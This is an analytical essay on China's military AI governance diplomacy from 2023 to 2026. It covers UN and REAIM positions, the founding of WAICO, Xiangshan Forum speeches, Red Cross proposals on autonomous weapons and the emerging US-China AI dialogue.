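Shen Jian spoke on the first day and, according to Fudan University's summary, described military AI as part of an "irreversible trend" in how armed forces are changing. He called for prudence, human control, multilateral consultations and respect for humanitarian principles. He wanted an "inclusive and consensus-based governance framework with universal participation". The summary contains no proposal for a treaty, an institution or a timetable, and no preference among the measures other delegates were discussing.

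China deserves some credit for taking part in a UN process that the United States avoided. But Shen's conditions were demanding. A framework that needs universal participation and consensus has little chance of containing firm rules soon when one major power is absent and another opposes anything binding. According to Yang, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has also called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now.

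### The REAIM summits

China has also taken part in talks outside the UN, with less enthusiasm over time. It endorsed the non-binding call to action from the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the blueprint from the second, in Seoul in September 2024. Chinese experts were still active in Seoul. Tsinghua University's security centre organised a session on governing military AI and reported that the summit drew participants from 96 countries and regions (CISS, 2024).

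The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed it, according to Geopolitechs.

China's foreign ministry did not explain the decision in the readout that Geopolitechs translated. Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, called for multilateralism and for "governance frameworks and standards based on broad consensus". China may have thought the declaration lacked broad enough support, but Li did not say so. The ministry also promised to strengthen exchanges with all countries.

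The explicit reasons come from Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily journalist. Jin argued that the declaration's principles, such as "responsible use", were vague, and that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology first. In Jin's account, China feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin also wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without "unreasonable rules".

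That last reason has little to do with where governments negotiate, since a strict UN treaty would limit China's freedom to act just as much. It also resembles Jin's explanation for the American refusal, that Washington wanted to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy. Jin was writing as a journalist, so the passage is not an official admission. But China's endorsement in The Hague suggests that the venue alone was not decisive, since the Hague text also came from outside the UN. China endorsed that text eight months before it announced the Initiative.

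### WAICO and the UN's new AI bodies

In July 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN, in Shanghai. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that 29 countries signed the agreement with China, while Lingua Sinica lists 29 members including China. Its list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no major Western economy. Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which showed some goodwill from the UN.

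WAICO does not contradict the Initiative's wording, since China never said that the UN should be the only place for cooperation on AI. It fits less well with the argument that rules need the participation of every state to be legitimate. By that standard, an organisation of about 30 countries has no better claim to write rules than the 35 that signed the REAIM declaration. The comparison would be unfair if WAICO only trained engineers and shared software, but Xi presented it as a way to promote both "AI development and governance", and some contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* see it as a rival to Western-led bodies. How well WAICO fits the argument depends largely on whether it brings its proposals to the UN or asks other countries to adopt standards that its members have already agreed.

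So far it appears to be a civilian organisation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of Xi's speech does not mention military uses. China also pledged 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional or political groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system.

The UN's new AI bodies also concentrate on civilian matters. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Guterres has described the panel's work as assessing AI's economic and social effects.

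The UN has also started a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November 2026, Russia proposed a draft resolution on support for the panel and the dialogue, and on the UN's role in discussing "non-military uses of AI". A committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even a draft about civilian AI divided the UN's members, which makes early agreement on an institution for military AI less likely.

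For now, the First Committee still handles military AI, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also address autonomous weapons. The draft report of the parties' November 2026 conference puts lethal autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda for a meeting in 2028, according to EconoTimes.

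## How officials presented it at Xiangshan, and the response abroad

The clearest official mention of the Initiative at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum is one clause in a vice foreign minister's 2024 speech. Military leaders have raised related concerns there, but published reports and summaries of their speeches do not name the Initiative. The table covers Chinese officials and military researchers who spoke at the forum between 2023 and 2026.

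| Year | Speaker | Position | Initiative named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman, Central Military Commission | Not in China Daily's report |
| 2024 | Chen Xiaodong | Vice foreign minister | Yes, in one clause |
| 2025 | Dong Jun | Defence minister | Not in Reuters' report |
| 2025 | You Guangrong | Researcher, Academy of Military Science | Not in China Daily's report |
| 2026 | Dong Jun | Defence minister | Not in the defence ministry's summary or Sputnik's report |
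| 2026 | Shang Shimin | Researcher, Academy of Military Science | Not in PLA Daily's report |

### The keynote speeches

General Zhang Youxia spoke at the Xiangshan Forum on 30 October 2023, twelve days after Xi announced the Initiative. Zhang was vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. His speech was an obvious chance to explain the AI initiative to a military audience, but *Mutual trust underlined at Beijing forum* (Jiang, 2023) reports that he instead presented the Global Security Initiative as the right direction for common security. His closest reference to AI was a promise that China would strengthen communication on security in "emerging fields", an official term that includes AI, outer space and the deep sea.

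Chen Xiaodong, the vice foreign minister, mentioned the Initiative by name in a speech in September 2024, but did not describe it or say that it deals with military AI or terrorists. In the full text, he went on in the same sentence to the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. He mentioned AI once more, at the end of a list of subjects on which China would work with developing countries.

Dong Jun's 2025 speech is easier to mistake for a presentation of the Initiative. The defence minister warned that "an obsession with absolute superiority in military strength" would lead to a divided world, Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that September. Chen heard several veiled criticisms of the United States in the speech and found it more hawkish than Dong's a year earlier. In Chen's account, Dong was talking about military power in general, but Li Chijiang used almost the same words about military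 AI at the REAIM summit five months later. Chinese officials evidently use the phrase for American power as a whole as well as for AI, so its use at Xiangshan does not show that the speaker means the Initiative.

On 16 September 2026, Dong came closer to a proposal on AI. *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he warned of the military misuse of emerging technologies and of risks spreading from one field to another. He suggested that countries discuss holding security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea to assess risks, share experience and work on rules. This is more practical than the Initiative's request for prudence, although Dong did not say who would take part or whether the talks would be held under the UN.

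The defence ministry's summary of the speech shortens all this to a phrase about stronger security governance in emerging fields. In the summary, Dong also praises Xi's "four major global initiatives", which do not include the AI initiative. That may be partly why defence ministers do not mention it.

### Officers and scholars

Military researchers and academics have said more about AI than the ministers have. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) reports remarks by You Guangrong of the Academy of Military Science at a 2025 seminar on technology and warfare. You Guangrong said that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and civilian technology, and asked countries to stay open to technological development "rather than seek isolation". The Initiative contains a similar objection to technological monopolies and exclusive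 groups. But that overlap also makes the request harder to grant, because governments have more reason to be careful about sharing equipment if it serves both armies and civilians.

Speaking as an academic, Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, told the forum that unequal technical capabilities were reducing developing countries' influence over AI rules, and that China wanted the UN to play a leading role. Saxena (2025), in *Worldview Weekly*, an India-based newsletter on Chinese policy, adds that Chen distinguished flaws inside AI models, such as biased data and opaque reasoning, from malicious uses, such as crimes committed with deepfakes. The Initiative covers both kinds of problem.

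Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that governing military AI had become a "fundamental consensus" for keeping international order. In the interview that Saxena summarises, Song also praised AI for providing "precise, all-domain situational awareness". This is one of the main advantages that commanders hope to gain from AI, and Song did not explain how to reconcile the two remarks.

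The Initiative's most explicit promotion came in a PLA Daily commentary on 15 September, as the 2026 forum began. In it, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science wrote that the Initiative gave the world systematic guidance that countries could put into effect. The academy oversees the association that founded the forum, so the article is probably close to the organisers' thinking, but Xie was not announcing government policy. His praise is generous, given that the Initiative has no timetable or means of verification.

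That day the forum held a session called "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance". Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who runs a strategic studies institute at the army's National University of Defense Technology, chaired it. Feng and Shen quote the two foreign panellists at some length but do not report any of Zhu's views.

Parallel sessions the next afternoon covered arms control, the military use of emerging technologies, and space. A PLA Daily reporter covered all three in one article, which does not always make clear who spoke at which session. Shang Shimin of the Academy of Military Science said that people were unwittingly handing over control of technology. Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said that nuclear arms control has fairly mature treaties and inspections, whereas emerging technologies change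 fast, have civilian as well as military uses and involve many more parties, so rules lag behind and verification is difficult.

Zhao Weibin, a researcher in the forum's secretariat, complained that space has too much "soft law" (voluntary principles) and no "hard law" (binding rules). According to the reporter, several experts thought all the emerging fields had the same problem. The description also fits the Initiative well, although Zhao was not criticising it.

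The same PLA Daily article combined language from two Chinese policy documents in one sentence, without naming either. The reporter wrote that China upholds the principles of being "people-centred" and of "AI for good", and that it opposes using AI to seek absolute military hegemony or harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Both slogans appear in the Initiative. The rest comes from the 2021 position paper, though the reporter wrote "hegemony" where the paper has "advantage".

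### Other security venues

Chinese diplomats have named the Initiative more readily in UN settings and at specialised organisations. The delegation to the chemical weapons watchdog named it in October 2024, as did China's April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI. The Chinese version of that submission, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, also gives the two slogans a military meaning that they lack in the Initiative. Under "people-centred", it says humans must bear final responsibility and keep weapon systems under their control. Under "AI for good", it says military AI should help preserve peace, comply with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians. The submission is therefore a better guide than the Initiative to what a Chinese officer means by "people-centred" military AI.

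Sun, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, mentioned the Initiative in August 2026 at a UN dialogue in Xi'an. The dialogue was about human development, so the mention is evidence that China was still using the Initiative in its diplomacy, but it is little evidence about security.

China has recently sent less senior representatives to the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, Asia's best-known defence conference. Dong spoke there in 2024, but a rear admiral from the National Defense University led the delegation in 2025. In 2026 Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the same university, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, represented China, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). The article, which is openly hostile to Beijing, reports that Meng's remarks on the strategic stability panel were mainly about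 nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control agreements. Professors and retired diplomats can explain existing policy, but they are unlikely to be given a new policy to announce.

China also hosts a public security forum in Lianyungang, which brings together police forces and would be a suitable place to discuss the Initiative's passage on terrorists and criminal groups. However, when Chen Xiaodong described its 2024 meeting, the theme was the Global Security Initiative. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2025, two panels dealt with AI, one of them partly with its role in armed conflict. Xinhua (2025) reported that participants widely agreed that people should keep control of life-and-death decisions. That principle is firmer than anything in the Initiative on weapons, but the participants' view did not bind any government.

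### Support and requests for firmer rules

Chinese speakers often cite broad international support, but not always for the AI initiative. At Xiangshan in 2024, Chen Xiaodong claimed the "support and appreciation of over 100 countries and international and regional organizations" for the Global Security Initiative, but gave no figure for the Global AI Governance Initiative. The 143 co-sponsors of China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building are better evidence of support for the AI initiative's ideas on development, but those governments were not endorsing the initiative's sentence on military AI.

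The warmest response at the 2026 session on AI safety came from Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security grouping that includes China and Russia. Feng and Shen report that Norov called the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) "very timely" and said the world needed an institution to supervise AI development. He was praising WAICO, not the Initiative. According to PLA Daily, he also warned against AI becoming an exclusive club for a few countries, an argument Chinese officials have made since 2023.

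Other guests mostly praised the forum or China's conduct. Ravindra Singh Panwar, an Indian defence researcher, told PLA Daily that Xiangshan was well suited to discussing new security problems. In 2025 Ahmed Saeed, who heads a Pakistani maritime institute, called China's armed forces "inherently non-aggressive", according to Li. Pakistan is China's largest arms customer and buys about 80% of its imported weapons from China, according to Morris and Gao in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter.

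Wu Shicun, a Chinese scholar of maritime affairs, gave Feng and Shen a more convincing reason for the forum's appeal. He said that even the defence minister of a small developing country gets a chance to speak there. Governments may value that opportunity without agreeing with China about AI.

Two foreign participants made specific requests. The first was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and sent an expert to the 2023 forum's session on the international security governance of AI. Shortly before the forum, in the ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, the expert called China's "people-centred approach" encouraging and connected it with the organisation's own emphasis on human control and judgement in war. The article refers to China's earlier papers on ethics and military AI, not to the Initiative. The expert may well have written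 it before the Initiative existed, since it mentions an appeal made on 5 October and says that the forum would meet "later this month".

The Red Cross asked governments to go beyond principles by prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, "such as those controlled by machine learning", or that target people directly, and by restricting all others. The expert saw parallels with China's division of weapons into unacceptable and acceptable systems, and encouraged China to build support for "clear legal red lines".

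The two proposed bans are similar, but they would differ greatly in scope. China's 2022 proposal would prohibit only weapons that have all five of its listed characteristics, while the Red Cross's would prohibit any weapon that has either of its two. The drone swarm that searches for command vehicles, for example, would fall outside the Chinese ban, but the Red Cross's would cover it if machine learning made its choice of targets unpredictable. The Red Cross and Guterres had asked governments to finish negotiating new rules by 2026, but that year the parties to the weapons convention agreed only to start drafting.

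Xie's commentary in PLA Daily makes the Red Cross sound closer to China's position than it was. Shortly after praising the Initiative, Xie cited Gilles Carbonnier, the organisation's vice-president, calling for binding international arrangements to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Xie then wrote that the forum's speakers broadly agreed that people must control the technology and that international rules must constrain its military use. They probably do agree on that much, but Carbonnier wanted rules that bind governments, and the Initiative is not binding.

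The second set of requests came from Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general and assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who sat on the 2026 panel with Norov. He wanted governments to define red lines for military AI and called for security audits of multinational AI companies that work in conflict areas. He also wanted the public to know who developed a system, who is using it and for what purpose. He proposed that independent experts carry out verification.

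Parts of Al Ketbi's proposals resemble the Initiative's on risk testing and accountability, but the Initiative has no equivalent of the red lines or the checks on military use. The proposed transparency would also be awkward for China, as it would for any military power that keeps its newest weapons secret.

### Sceptics and low-level delegations

Morris and Gao judged the 2025 forum to be "an exercise in agenda-setting more than genuine multilateral exchange". They argued that China was using it more to consolidate an alternative vision of global governance than to bridge differences with the West, and that this could deepen divisions if it led to parallel institutions. They were writing about the Global Governance Initiative, launched shortly before the forum, so their criticism applies to the Global AI Governance Initiative only by extension. The criticism has become somewhat stronger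 since China founded WAICO.

There is some evidence against such a harsh reading. Saxena reports that Cui Hongjian, a Beijing professor, argues the forum keeps people talking when direct contact between their governments has broken down. Speakers can also disagree in public at Xiangshan, even if the hosts choose the themes. In 2025, American, Russian, European and Ukrainian speakers all discussed the war in Ukraine there, and Chinese and Israeli participants had a heated exchange that spread widely online. Saxena describes the Chinese scholars' ideas on AI at length without judging the Initiative.

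The United States and its allies sent only defence attachés in 2025, according to Morris and Gao. Laurie Chen also reported that Western delegations were relatively low-level, and that some said they had come to learn more about China's military build-up and its opaque leadership. Attendance is a poor measure of opinion on AI, because governments also had Taiwan and the South China Sea to consider. In 2026 a senior French official joined the plenary sessions, and American and Iranian representatives attended the same discussion, according to Feng and Li.

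David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, was sceptical for a different reason. He told Feng and Shen at the 2026 forum that AI arms control was not yet possible and that countries would do best to discuss how they see and use the technology. China could easily accept this advice, since the Initiative calls for governments to exchange information and does not require them to give up any weapon, but the Red Cross would consider the advice too modest.

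### The AI dialogue between China and the United States

American and Chinese officials had tried such a discussion in Geneva in 2024, but made no meaningful progress, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie warned against a "chips for safety" bargain in which Washington would relax those controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety.

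Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed the dialogue but described its purpose more broadly, saying the two countries should make AI serve "the progress of human civilisation" and the common well-being of the international community (Malay Mail, 2026). His wording is close to that of the Initiative's first proposal.

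In the Initiative, China asked countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Bessent wanted to go further and keep the models away from these groups altogether, which would be difficult to combine with the Initiative's support for open-source AI.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The round's agenda also included tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment. Including AI in trade talks gave the two governments an established channel for discussing it, but also placed it alongside the economic disputes that had complicated the Geneva meeting.

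Xi and Trump expanded the arrangement during Xi's state visit to the United States that week. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that the American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

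The incident channel could be more useful in a crisis than another statement of principles. If an autonomous drone attacked the wrong ship, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the strike. But Xinhua's announcement does not define "incident" or mention weapons, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a military accident.
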